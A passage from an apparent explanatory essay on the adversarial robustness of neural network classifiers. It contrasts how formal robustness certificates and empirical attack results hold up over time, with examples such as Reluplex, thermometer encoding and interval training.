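| Someone gets a better figure | Adversarial training at 8/255: 47% in 2018, about 74% in 2024 | Certified accuracy at 2/255: 50.0% in 2018, 64.5% in 2026 |

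Only the first row contains errors. A correct proof is protected against that kind of ageing but not the other two. Apart from the doubt about rounding, Reluplex's proofs about the collision-avoidance networks are as true as they were in 2017, but they concern a prototype, and current verifiers are much faster.

### Fixed weights and retraining

A certificate is a statement about one function on one set of inputs. It doesn't mention time or the attacks people know about, so it can't expire while the weights and the way the computer runs the network stay the same. An attack result can become outdated even if nobody touches the network. (Bounds on average accuracy are an exception among the proofs, since the distribution of inputs can change.)

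Retraining produces a different function, and the old certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate is still true, but only of the old network.

We can sometimes reuse a proof after a small change to a network's weights. The pencil-and-paper network has a margin of at least 0.5 on its square. Suppose training moves each of the four weights in its first layer by at most 0.01. Each pre-activation then changes by at most 0.02 on the square, and the margin changes by at most 0.04, so the margin is still at least 0.46. In a deep network, retraining usually changes every weight, and worst-case bounds on the combined effect quickly become too large to be useful. It is then simpler to run the verifier again, which repeats the calculation using the theorem already proved.

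### Does theory last because it claims less?

Proofs may survive because their claims are modest, and equally modest experimental claims might survive too. Some evidence supports this. The developers of cascade adversarial training, the second ICLR defence that held up, claimed only 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues note that these claims were weaker than the others because the developers had tested the defence with a strong attack. If the developers of thermometer encoding had claimed 25% instead of 80%, their claim would also have survived.

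But they had no way of knowing that 25% was low enough. A proof limits what one may claim, but a proven result can be better than what remains of a bolder claim after an attack. Later in 2018, interval training reached a certified accuracy of 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the 30% to which attacks had reduced thermometer encoding at almost the same radius. The part of LipSDP that failed was also the part that claimed more than a valid proof could support.

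Theorems in a paper don't necessarily prove that its defence is robust either. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 came with many theorems, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as "mostly unrelated to the actual defense proposal". The theorems may all be true, but their attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5%.

The objection is stronger for security. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that an attacker only has to find one route that a defence leaves open. A certificate protects only against changes inside its ball. Some certificates may have lasted partly because an attacker who can rotate the image, or change it by more than ε, has no need to break them.
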